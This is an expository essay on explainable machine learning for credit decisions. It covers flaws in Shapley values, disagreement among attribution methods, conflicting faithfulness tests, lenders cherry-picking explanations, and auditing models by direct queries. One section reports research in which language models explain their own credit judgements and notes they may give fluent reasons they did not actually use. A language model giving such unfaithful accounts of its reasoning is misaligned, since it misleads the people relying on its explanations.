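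Shapley values can even rank an irrelevant feature first. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a model with four features whose output is 1 only if feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. When all four are off, the last three guarantee an output of 0 regardless of feature 1, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet it scores 0.172, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.120 that each of the other three scores.

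For 62 percent of the 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one by Shapley value on at least one of the 16 possible inputs. This figure overstates how often the problem occurs, because a single misranked input is enough to count a function. Across all functions and inputs, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10 percent of cases and ranks first in under 0.2 percent. Misrankings were often more frequent in decision trees trained on six small benchmark datasets, occurring in between 3 and 59 percent of cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they are possible with any number of yes-or-no features.

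The features in these examples are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values agree, and switching between them would not help. A more promising reply is that the sign of the Shapley value for savings shows that they counted in the applicant's favour but were not enough for approval. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reply because the feature plays no part in producing or changing the prediction. They are right about this applicant, since no amount of savings would have changed the refusal.

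But their test is only one definition of importance, and it also gives odd results. For an applicant with a job, sufficient income and sufficient savings, the job counts as relevant because job and income together guarantee approval. Yet losing the job would make no difference, since the savings would then secure the loan. The job's Shapley value here is zero, which seems at least as sensible as calling the job relevant. The examples refute the claim that a large Shapley value means the feature helped to determine this decision, but they don't show that the value is wrong as an average contribution.

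Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they appear in the minimal sets, with more weight on small sets. This always gives irrelevant features a score of zero, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

They also report a separate problem with estimation. On the trees from the six datasets, the SHAP package ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values in only 3.5 percent of 3,200 cases. This much disagreement is surprising for models with at most ten features, and near-ties or the software's settings may explain some of it. Still, a dispute about SHAP scores may be due to estimation and have nothing to do with the theory.

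### Four cases against removal importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman criticize Shapley values from a statistical standpoint. Besides objecting to poor submodels and problems of interpretation, they see no reason why importance should add up across features, especially when features interact. They also object to the amount of computation, because accurate estimates of the global score can require refitting the model on a number of feature sets proportional to the sample size, which may mean thousands of refits.

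They would replace Shapley's axioms with three others. A feature should score zero exactly when the best prediction does not depend on it, its score should not change with its correlation to other features, and in a linear model its score should equal its squared weight. Conditional Shapley values fail all three. The decorrelated version of removal importance satisfies them but is hard to estimate.

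Four cases illustrate the argument. In each, the outcome is βX1 + γX2 + … + γXd + noise, every feature has a variance of 1, and the goal is to measure the importance of X1. The features are either independent or exact copies of one another.

| Case | Features | Removal importance of X1 | Shapley value of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only X1 has a weight (γ = 0) | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2. Only X1 has a weight (γ = 0) | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
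| 3. All except X1 have a weight (β = 0) | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4. All except X1 have a weight (β = 0) | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

The last entry differs from their 2023 preprint, which gives γ²d². When all the features are identical, the other d − 1 add up to (d − 1)γ times a single feature, so they explain a variance of γ²(d − 1)². By symmetry, each of the d features gets an equal share, γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten features and γ = 1, the total is 81 and X1 gets 8.1. The preprint's formula would assign 100 to X1, which is more than the total and so violates the efficiency axiom.

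The correction makes the score smaller but does not change the argument. In case 4, X1 has no weight but still gets a score that grows with the number of features. In case 2, X1 has all the weight, and its score shrinks towards zero as copies are added. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that correlation distorts Shapley values just as it distorts removal importance, and that Shapley values are also more complicated and require more computation.

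Whether case 4 is an error depends on what the score is used to claim. A score of 8.1 is misleading about the weights, but X1 carries the same information as its copies, as in Owen and Prieur's example. A removal score of zero for all ten features hides this. An analyst can remove the copies as a group, and can also treat them as one feature when computing Shapley values, in which case the group gets the full 81.

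### A protected characteristic outside the model

The choice between the versions matters most when a lender has left out a protected characteristic but kept a proxy for it. Suppose the model predicts losses as X1 + 0.5·P, where P is a score based on the applicant's postcode. Applicants fall into two groups of equal size, A and B, and the model does not take group as an input. The average of P is 0.6 in group B and −0.6 in group A, the overall variance of P is 1, and X1 is independent of both group and postcode. An applicant from group B has X1 = 0.5 and P = 1, so their predicted loss is 1 above average. The auditor knows each applicant's group and can add it to the list of features.

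| Feature | Marginal | Conditional, group not listed | Conditional, group listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (ratio) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P (postcode score) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Group | 0 | Not scored | 0.15 |

The marginal scores correctly show that the model does not use the group field and that the postcode raised this applicant's predicted loss by 0.5. A reader who did not know that postcode is a proxy for group could conclude that the audit found no problem.

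When group is on the list of features, the conditional scores are evidence that an applicant's group helps to predict the model's output. Chen and colleagues mention this as a way to detect bias from a sensitive feature that the developer has excluded. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the same property might lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model is sensitive to a feature it never receives. Both descriptions of the 0.15 are correct. It is evidence of a link between group and output, but it would be false to report it as the model's use of group.

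The 0.15 also doesn't measure the size of the difference between the groups. Every member of group B gets a group score of 0.15 and every member of group A gets −0.15, a gap of 0.3, but the gap in average predictions is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The conditional version attributes half of that gap to group and the other half to postcode.

An auditor who has the group data can compare the groups' average predictions directly. Chen and colleagues partly concede this when they note that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can also identify proxies. Marginal scores are useful after that because they add up to the prediction, so their group averages show which inputs the gap comes through. Here the postcode's score averages 0.3 in group B and −0.3 in group A, which accounts for all of the 0.6 gap, and the ratio accounts for none.

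Neither version shows whether the gap reflects a mere proxy or ability to pay, which is also true of removal scores for a group of features. The Shapley values would be the same if P measured savings instead of postcode and savings differed between the groups to the same extent.

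## How often the measures conflict in practice, and how people choose

In small examples, we can work out the correct Shapley values by hand and check other results against them. Analysts usually can't do this for a real credit model, and many instead run several methods on the same prediction and compare the results. The same two explanations can look similar or contradictory depending on which statistic the analyst uses to measure agreement.

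### Measuring agreement

Suppose two methods score five features for one refused applicant. A positive score means the feature raised the predicted risk, and the ranks are based on absolute scores.

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.40 (1st) | 0.35 (1st) |
| Income | 0.25 (2nd) | 0.10 (4th) |
| Loan length | 0.15 (3rd) | −0.30 (2nd) |
| Account age | 0.10 (4th) | 0.20 (3rd) |
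| Recent credit applications | 0.05 (5th) | 0.02 (5th) |

There are several ways to compare the two lists:

- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that both lists have in common. With k = 3, both include the ratio and loan length, so the overlap is 2/3.
- Sign agreement counts only shared top features that have the same sign. Loan length fails, which leaves 1/3.
- Rank agreement counts only shared top features in the same position. Only the ratio qualifies, so this is also 1/3.
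- Rank correlation uses every feature. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here it gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.
- Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order, which is 8 out of 10.

The results range from 0.33 to 0.8. The methods disagree about whether the length of the loan counted against the applicant, but the rank correlation of 0.7 doesn't reflect this, so it looks more reassuring than it should.

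Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based their statistics for measuring disagreement on interviews with 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said two explanations disagreed if the top features, their order or their signs differed. One described two explanations of a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other. But 24 of the 25 thought the scores were not comparable, because LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP reports Shapley values. The researchers recruited through mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so data scientists in general may run into disagreements less often.

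### Six methods on the same predictions

Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement on four datasets. Two were tables. The COMPAS data, named after a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the other table has 20 features for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. The remaining datasets were 127,600 sentences from news articles and the ImageNet collection of photographs. The final version of the study, published in 2024, covers six models: four for the tables (a logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network) and one neural network each for text and images.

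They compared six local methods. LIME and KernelSHAP alter the input and observe how the prediction changes. The other four use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly:

- The plain gradient uses this rate as the score.
- SmoothGrad averages the rate over slightly altered copies of the input.
- Gradient × Input multiplies the rate by the feature's value.
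- Integrated Gradients averages the rate along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies it by the distance between them.

Of the methods the study compares, only KernelSHAP computes one of the four main measures, the Shapley value. The study does not cover permutation or removal importance, which are global measures. It covers weights only indirectly, through the plain gradient, which ranks a logistic regression's features by their weights. The study therefore shows how often local methods conflict, but not how often the four main measures do.

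For the neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Rank agreement fell as the researchers counted more of the top features, so the methods matched more often in first place than further down. Agreement was sometimes lower in the German loan data than in COMPAS. Agreement for neural networks was similar to or lower than for logistic regression.

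The researchers call a disagreement non-trivial if agreement is below 0.75 or rank correlation is below 0.5. Some agreement statistics come closer to 0.75 by chance than others. For COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of seven features, and any two sets of five must share at least three. Two random rankings would therefore have an average overlap of 0.71, just below the threshold, but an average rank agreement of only 0.14. The study reports higher values for overlap than for rank agreement on these data, but random rankings would show the same pattern.

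The study gives more exact figures for text and images:

| Data | Methods | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Most pairs | Rank agreement, top 11 words | Below 0.1 |
| Text | Gradient × Input and plain gradient | Overlap, top 11 words | 0.61 |
| Text | LIME and the other five, on average | Rank correlation | 0.27 |
| Text | KernelSHAP and the other five, on average | Rank correlation | 0.11 |
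| Images, by patch | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Images, by patch | LIME and KernelSHAP | Top-k overlap | 0.95 |
| Images, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 |

The table uses different methods for large patches of an image than for single pixels. Explanations agree on patches and disagree on pixels, which could be due to the size of the regions or to the methods. LIME and KernelSHAP, the methods used on patches, may agree partly because both hide parts of the image and fit a linear model to the results.

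On the tabular data, the plain gradient also agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed much less with each other. This is because the first pair measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a feature, while the second measures how much the feature's actual value contributed compared with a baseline. In a linear model, the first pair returns the weights, and the second returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value (if the baseline is zero). A feature with a large weight and a value of zero therefore scores high on the first pair and zero on the second.

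A good part of the disagreement therefore comes from the methods measuring different things. Sampling error probably explains little of it, because the researchers either added samples until the scores stabilized or used far more samples than usual. Retraining explains none of it, because they applied every method to the same fixed model.

An auditor shouldn't settle a conflict between measures by majority vote. On text, KernelSHAP agreed less with the other methods than LIME did, but four of the six methods use gradients, so a vote would mostly reflect what gradients measure. Developers can also influence agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to control how much explanations disagree when training a model. Such training might make the model easier to explain, but two explanations can agree and both misdescribe the model.

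### How data scientists settle a conflict

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed each of 25 people five pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants. Thirteen were academics and 12 worked in industry, and about half had taken part in the interviews. In 68 percent of responses, they said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with strong disagreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods conflict.

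Participants who saw a disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They answered "it depends" in 38 percent of cases. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time and Gradient × Input only 7 percent of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in general, for example because it had a better theory or a more recent paper (33 percent).
- One explanation matched their intuition (32 percent).
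- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables (23 percent).

Only the second reason concerns the explanation itself, and relying on it is risky in an audit. If a model relies on race, a faithful explanation may look implausible, and a reviewer who trusts intuition might discard it. An unexpected sign on a feature's importance can also be correct, as with a suppressor variable.

The researchers also asked how participants dealt with such conflicts at work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had encountered them. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two mentioned measures such as fidelity. The abstract's conclusion that practitioners often rely on ad hoc heuristics is fair, but the paper's figure of 86 percent represents only 12 out of 14 people.

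Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, later found similar habits when they asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Feature attribution was the most common type, but the 24 people who used it (70.6 percent) named 16 different techniques. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9 percent), followed by popularity (47.1 percent). Only 29.4 percent mentioned rigorous research. To check the results, 44.1 percent compared them with expert knowledge and 35.3 percent used quantitative metrics, while 23.5 percent either did not check faithfulness or assumed it.

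With 34 respondents, each of these percentages has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 17 points, even if the sample was random. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that it may not have been, since people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to reply. In fact, 76.5 percent of respondents said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. But 44.1 percent did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so some may have been satisfied with wrong explanations. Only three respondents (8.8 percent) gave regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey is weak evidence of how auditors choose.

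Researchers have not made choosing a measure easier. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from major machine learning conferences. It labeled 77 percent as proposing a new method and only 11 percent as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88 percent of a sample of 25, which is accurate enough to support a difference this large.

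### Testing which explanation is faithful

An obvious way to settle a conflict is to test which explanation is more faithful to the model. The trouble is that there are many tests, and they conflict as well. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2023 paper, compared several tests of local explanations on tabular data and found that they did not agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three existing tests:

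- Sufficiency keeps only the features that an explanation names. The less the prediction falls, the better the explanation.
- Comprehensiveness removes those features and keeps the rest. The more the prediction falls, the better.
- Infidelity changes the input and compares the change that the scores imply with the actual change in the prediction. A smaller squared difference is better.

They show that, for any two of these tests, there is a model and a pair of explanations that the tests rank in opposite order.

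Features that can stand in for each other are enough to cause this kind of conflict. Suppose a model predicts a 10 percent risk of default for a loan applicant whose debt-to-income ratio, income and loan length are all ordinary. A high ratio, a low income or both together add 60 percentage points, and a long loan adds 20. The model therefore predicts a 90 percent risk for an applicant with a high ratio, a low income and a long loan. "Removing" a feature here means replacing it with an ordinary value.

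| Features named | Fall if the model keeps only these | Fall if the model loses these |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 20 points | 0 |
| Loan length | 60 points | 20 points |
| Ratio and loan length | 0 | 20 points |
| Ratio and income | 20 points | 60 points |

If an explanation is limited to one feature, the ratio scores best on sufficiency and loan length scores best on comprehensiveness. If it is limited to two, the ratio and loan length score best on sufficiency, while the ratio and income score best on comprehensiveness. The importance measures disagree in a similar way. Comprehensiveness resembles removal importance, because the ratio scores nothing while income is still there to replace it. Sufficiency resembles the measure of what a feature explains alone.

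Even a single test can rank two explanations in opposite orders, depending on how the analyst changes the input. The Shapley values for this prediction are 30 points each for the ratio and income and 20 for loan length. Another explanation could give each feature the amount the prediction falls when that feature alone is removed, which is 0, 0 and 20. If the analyst tests infidelity by removing one feature at a time, the second explanation has no error, while the Shapley values overstate the falls for the ratio and income. If the analyst removes all three at once, the prediction falls by 80 points, which matches the sum of the Shapley values, but the second explanation's values add up to only 20.

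Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because an evaluator still has to decide which changes to the input matter, which response from the model would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine these choices. An auditor who wants to know whether the named reasons would have been enough for a refusal should use sufficiency, and one who wants to know whether the refusal depended on them should use comprehensiveness.

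The tests can still detect some bad explanations. If an explanation named a feature that the model ignores, keeping only that feature would reduce the predicted risk by the full 80 points, and removing it would have no effect. No explanation in the table does worse than this on either test. But the tests can't show which of several reasonable explanations is best unless we first choose which question to ask.

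### A benchmark with known answers

Another approach is to generate data from a known formula, so that the correct scores are also known. Katakam (2026) did this in *AGOP-IxG* for three tasks with 20 features each, of which only five or six mattered. Katakam compared four standard methods with a new one, AGOP-IxG, which resembles Gradient × Input but filters the gradient to keep only the patterns that are strong across the training data.

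Katakam also ran a retraining test on two real datasets, one about income in the US census and one about credit card defaults. The test averages each method's scores into a global ranking, replaces the top features with their average values and trains the model again. A ranking counts as better if accuracy falls faster as more features are replaced. In the table, the synthetic columns show the average rank correlation with the correct scores, and the last two columns show each method's place in the retraining test.

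| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions | Census income | Card default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 5th | 3rd |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 4th | 2nd |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 3rd | 1st |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1st | 4th |
| Gradient × Input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2nd | 5th |

The new method, AGOP-IxG, did best on all three synthetic tasks but came last on the census data. LIME was worst on two synthetic tasks and best on the credit card default data. Katakam treats the real-data results as close to a tie because the methods' scores differed by less than 3 percent on each dataset. He also points out that the retraining test assesses a global ranking, while AGOP-IxG is designed to explain single cases.

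The card default data could hardly have separated the methods anyway. The original network was right 77.4 percent of the time, but about 78 percent of the customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" would do as well. Removing important features can't reduce accuracy much when the model barely beats a constant guess, if at all.

The synthetic results are clearer, but the "correct" scores also depend on a definition. Katakam defines them as the gradient of the true formula multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. One formula includes a squared feature, x², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1, this definition gives a score of 2, but the Shapley value is x² − 1 = 0, so a perfect calculation of Shapley values would be marked wrong on this feature. The definition is closer to the new method's formula, but this can't fully explain the method's lead, since plain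 Gradient × Input did poorly.

The benchmark's correct scores also come from the formula that generated the data, whereas an audit concerns the trained model. On the two harder tasks, Katakam's networks reached 100 percent accuracy on their training data, even on labels that random noise had changed, so they had probably learned to use some of the irrelevant features. SHAP gave irrelevant features 41 and 50 percent of the total score on these tasks, compared with 24 and 40 percent for AGOP-IxG. This counts against SHAP in the benchmark, but some of it may accurately reflect what the networks did. Katakam accepts this for cases that a network misclassified and excludes them, but a network can also use an irrelevant feature and still get the answer right.

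### Language models that explain their own credit judgements

Users can also ask a language model for its reasons, which gives them another explanation to compare. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared such answers with SHAP. The researchers gave three small open models (versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters) the details of Lending Club loans and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full. The language models had not been trained on the loan records. For comparison, the researchers trained a boosted-tree model on the same 21 features.

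In one study, researchers computed SHAP scores for 250 loans. They also gave language models the name of each feature and asked whether it would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. The answers often didn't match the SHAP scores. The language models also ranked features quite differently from boosted trees, but both rankings could be right because they describe different models.

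AlMarri and colleagues use SHAP as the baseline and check the language models' answers against it. They interpret a mismatch as a sign that a model's explanation may be plausible but wrong. That is a sensible default, since a language model can give a fluent reason that it didn't use. But a mismatch can have other causes. The question about features doesn't mention a particular applicant, so the answer may describe lending in general, while a SHAP score describes one prediction. Nine of the 21 features are categories, such as the purpose of the loan, and it isn't clear what a positive effect of "purpose" would mean.

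The SHAP baseline also has problems. To save computing time, the researchers used only four random orderings of the features per loan and five typical borrowers to fill in missing values, so the scores contain some sampling error. SHAP can also create impossible applications, such as a large loan with the monthly instalment for a small one, because the instalment is determined by the loan amount, the interest rate and the number of months. Nobody knows how a language model responds to such applications.

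An auditor could test the explanations more directly by asking about a specific applicant, changing one feature at a time in the prompt and checking whether the probability moves in the stated direction. With 21 features, this would take 22 predictions per loan, compared with about 440 for the SHAP scores. For features such as the interest rate, the auditor would also have to change the instalment to keep the application realistic.

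## What a score can prove when the provider wants a favourable answer

Unlike the data scientists in these surveys, a lender explaining a refusal has a stake in which explanation it chooses, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations computed after a decision are useful when everyone involved wants the same thing, but close to worthless as evidence otherwise.

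### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Developers who debug their own model are in what Bordt and colleagues call a cooperative setting. If a SHAP chart misleads them, they waste their own time, so they have good reason to try a second method and to take an awkward result seriously. Scientific research is also a cooperative setting, and medical diagnosis is one to some degree.

A lender and a refused applicant are in an adversarial setting because the applicant wants to know whether there are grounds for a complaint, and the lender would rather there were none. This is true even when the lender is honest. It may compute three explanations, send the one that looks most sensible, and believe it has done the applicant a favour.

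Many audits fall somewhere between debugging and dispute. For example, a company may want an auditor to find bugs but not want a regulator to read about them. Still, the distinction explains why a method's success in debugging is weak evidence that it will work in a dispute.

### Five choices open to the provider

A provider usually chooses the model, and even once the model is fixed, the provider has several more decisions to make before it can report a score.

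- The measure. Bordt and colleagues explained one person's prediction with four methods. SHAP gave a large score to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals (changes to the input that would reverse the decision) ranked the ninth feature highest.
- The version. In the earlier Shapley example, income scored nothing in the marginal version and ranked first in the conditional one.
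- The reference data, from which SHAP fills in absent features. If everyone in the reference data has the same sex as the applicant, the marginal score for sex is zero, however heavily the model relies on it.
- The grouping of features. Suppose a postcode has a score of 0.5 and the next four features have 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. If the lender replaces the postcode with five neighbourhood statistics that score 0.1 each, none of them makes the top four.
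- The random seed, both for training the model and for any sampling in the explanation. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify heart traces, attributions from accurate models trained with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52.

It matters who makes the choices when reasonable choices lead to different rankings, because the provider can then compute several rankings and report the most convenient one. A provider can also obtain a rare ranking by training many models and picking one that produces it. At the 8 percent flip rate that Caraker and colleagues found for income and the debt-to-income ratio, a lender that trained 20 models would have about an 81 percent chance of getting at least one with the less common order.

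Stating a claim precisely can settle which measure and version to use, though it often leaves the reference data, the grouping and the seed open. For example, a conditional Shapley value is the wrong evidence for the claim that the deployed model does not use income, whatever the provider prefers. Bordt and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that there is no objective reason to prefer one explanation over another.

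Applicants also can't rely on a bad explanation looking wrong. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real tumour data and another on the same data with random labels. The first was 96 percent accurate and the second had no real pattern to learn, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

Researchers have also manipulated SHAP and LIME explanations to hide discrimination, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. But a provider rarely needs to do this. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, whose lender refuses her a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender's stated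 policy is to report the explanation that changes the fewest features, so it should have given her the second one. Alice can't tell that the lender broke its policy, because she sees only the first explanation.

### Why scores can do no better than guessing

Even if the provider makes every choice honestly and reports exact SHAP scores, an auditor may be unable to answer simple questions about the model from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness, which is called efficiency in the Shapley axioms, means that the scores add up to the prediction minus a baseline, such as the average prediction. Linearity, also a Shapley axiom, means that a feature's score for a sum of models is the sum of its scores for each model.

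In the theorem, an auditor answers a yes-or-no question about the model by applying any rule to the scores. We can judge the rule by adding its accuracy when the true answer is yes to its accuracy when the true answer is no. Tossing a coin gives 50 + 50 = 100 percent, and always answering yes gives the same total, 100 + 0.

Two hypothetical models predict default from the debt-to-income ratio alone, in a population whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Model A's predicted risk equals the ratio. Model B's predicted risk falls steadily from 90 to 70 percent as the ratio rises from 70 to 90, and is 42.5 percent at all other ratios. An applicant with a ratio of 80 asks whether paying off some debt would lower the predicted risk.

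| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at a ratio of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP score of the ratio | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Prediction at a ratio of 75 | 75% | 85% |

The correct answer is yes for model A and no for model B, but their scores are identical, so a rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two models alike. If it answers yes 70 percent of the time, it is right 70 percent of the time about A and 30 percent about B. These rates again add up to 100 percent, and no other rule that uses only the scores can do better. This happens because completeness ties the score to a comparison with the whole population, while the applicant is asking what happens close to a ratio of 80.

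Adding more features doesn't remove the ambiguity. If a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, each SHAP score is the height of that feature's curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height, so every score is ambiguous in the same way.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the result holds for any moderately rich class of models, which roughly means any class that contains pairs like A and B. Neural networks easily qualify, but linear models don't. If the auditor knew the model was linear, a score of 0.30 for someone 30 points above the average ratio would imply a weight of 0.01 per point, and the auditor could work out the effect of any change. The theorem covers several questions auditors care about, including what an applicant could do to get a different decision and whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

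This result concerns what the score can guarantee. Model B is odd, and an auditor who knows that lenders' models usually predict more risk at higher ratios would guess A and probably be right. But that knowledge does not come from the score, and in a dispute the auditor would have to check that this model follows the usual pattern.

### Asking the model directly

The auditor can settle the applicant's question with one query, by entering a ratio of 75 and seeing whether the prediction falls. Bilodeau and colleagues make the same point more generally. They find that once someone has defined the task concretely, evaluating the model many times can beat far more complicated attribution methods.

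Questions about a whole population need more queries, but often not many. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's decisions depend on the applicant's recorded sex. The auditor draws 300 real applications at random, changes only that field and compares the decisions. If the change would alter the decision for at least 1 percent of applicants, the chance that it alters none of the 300 is at most 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. This holds however complicated the model is and however many features it has.

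Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that query access makes the provider's explanations redundant. An examiner needs to query the model even to check that the explanations relate to it at all. With that access, the examiner can skip the explanations and test for the problem directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner chooses.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can still be useful at that point. In the *XAudit* (2022) experiments, explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst-case results were much less encouraging. The study leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, so the saving may disappear when the provider has reason to mislead. A cautious auditor could still use the lender's explanations to choose what to query, and base its conclusions only on the query results.

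Checking the explanations is harder than checking the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove that an auditor or group of users who collect decisions and their explanations and test them for consistency may need an impractically large number of queries, especially when there are many features. The number depends mainly on how local the explanations are. An explanation that applies only to very similar people can be contradicted only by another similar person, and such people are rare. If "similar" means falling in the same tenth of the population on each of ten independent features, only one person in ten billion qualifies.

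Direct queries test only what the auditor thought to check, so the test of 300 applications would find no effect in a model that ignores sex but uses a proxy for it. Changing one field of a real application can also produce an unrealistic one.

### What an explanation rules out

The guessing theorem covers complete and linear methods. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly whether the recipient of an explanation learns anything from it beyond what the prediction alone revealed. This question also applies to gradients and counterfactuals.

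Their definition of an informative explanation starts from the set of all models the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for the applicant rules out every model that predicts something else for them. The explanation is informative if it then narrows the set further in a way that affects predictions for other people. More exactly, there must be some chance of drawing a random sample of people for whom the explanation rules out a combination of predictions that was possible before.

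Suppose first that the auditor knows the model is a tree with a single split on the ratio, so it gives one prediction below the split and another above it. The applicant with a ratio of 80 has a predicted risk of 80 percent and a SHAP score of 0.30. The score implies that the average predicted risk is 50 percent, so the tree can't give everyone a risk of 80 percent, which the prediction alone would have allowed. Even if the lower-risk group has a predicted risk of zero, it must contain at least 37.5 percent of the population. Only 20 percent of people have a ratio above 80, so this group must lie below the split. Everyone with a ratio under 37.5 therefore has a predicted risk of at most 42.5 percent. If the lender refuses people whose predicted risk is above 50 percent, the auditor has learned from one refusal that the model approves everyone with a ratio under 37.5.

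If the tree can have any number of splits, it can give any predictions to 1,000 other people with different ratios without changing the applicant's prediction or score. The splits can isolate each person in a range of ratios so narrow that it hardly affects the average prediction, and the predictions everywhere else can be set to bring the average back to 50 percent. The score therefore doesn't restrict the tree's predictions for those 1,000 people, or for any other finite sample.

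The same result holds with several features, though the argument is more involved. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. It is also uninformative when the model adds up a separate tree of unlimited depth for each feature. Günther and colleagues prove that collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help. The argument holds even if the provider is honest.

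Perfect correlation can make even simple models a problem. Suppose two credit bureaus report whether an applicant has ever missed a payment, and they always agree. Half of applicants have missed one, and the model predicts a risk of 80 percent for them and 20 percent for the rest. For someone with a missed payment, the marginal scores of the two reports are:

| What the model reads | First bureau | Second bureau |
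|---|---|---|
| First report only | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second report only | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average of both | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For any real applicant, all three models make the same prediction. An auditor who knows the average prediction already knows that the scores must sum to 0.30, and how that total is split adds no information about anyone's prediction. The split does show which report the model uses, which an auditor may well want to know, but the definition covers only predictions for cases that occur.

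The definition is demanding because it counts only what the recipient can exclude with certainty. A tree with thousands of slivers therefore remains a possibility, even though a lender would not normally get one by training on loan records. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful in debugging and exploration, and they leave arguments based on probability to later work. The definition is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all. For trees with at most K levels of splits, their proof relies on a sample of about 2 to the power of K people, which is 8 for three levels and over a billion for 30. A score for a fairly deep tree may count as informative while excluding very little.

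### Explanation Cards

If an explanation is informative only for well-behaved models, the provider could supply evidence that its model behaves well. This is the idea behind *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). An explanation card supplements an explanation with information about its stability and plain instructions on what the reader may conclude from it.

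One example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the explanation is that savings of 100 German marks would have secured the loan. This leaves open whether 200 marks would also be enough, and whether the advice would still apply if the applicant changed jobs first. According to the card, any amount above 100 marks works, provided that the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. An applicant would be unlikely to guess the condition about the checking account.

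A card for SHAP has to do more, because a feature's score can behave differently from the prediction. In an example about heart disease, the researchers raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed. The predicted risk fell, even though the scores for age rise with age among similar patients, because changing age also changed the scores of other features. A doctor who saw only the scores for age would naturally infer that the model predicts more risk for older patients. The card therefore shows how much the prediction changes when age alone varies within a region around the 50 most similar patients. If the range is wide, the card includes a warning to the doctor not to read the scores as the effect of age.

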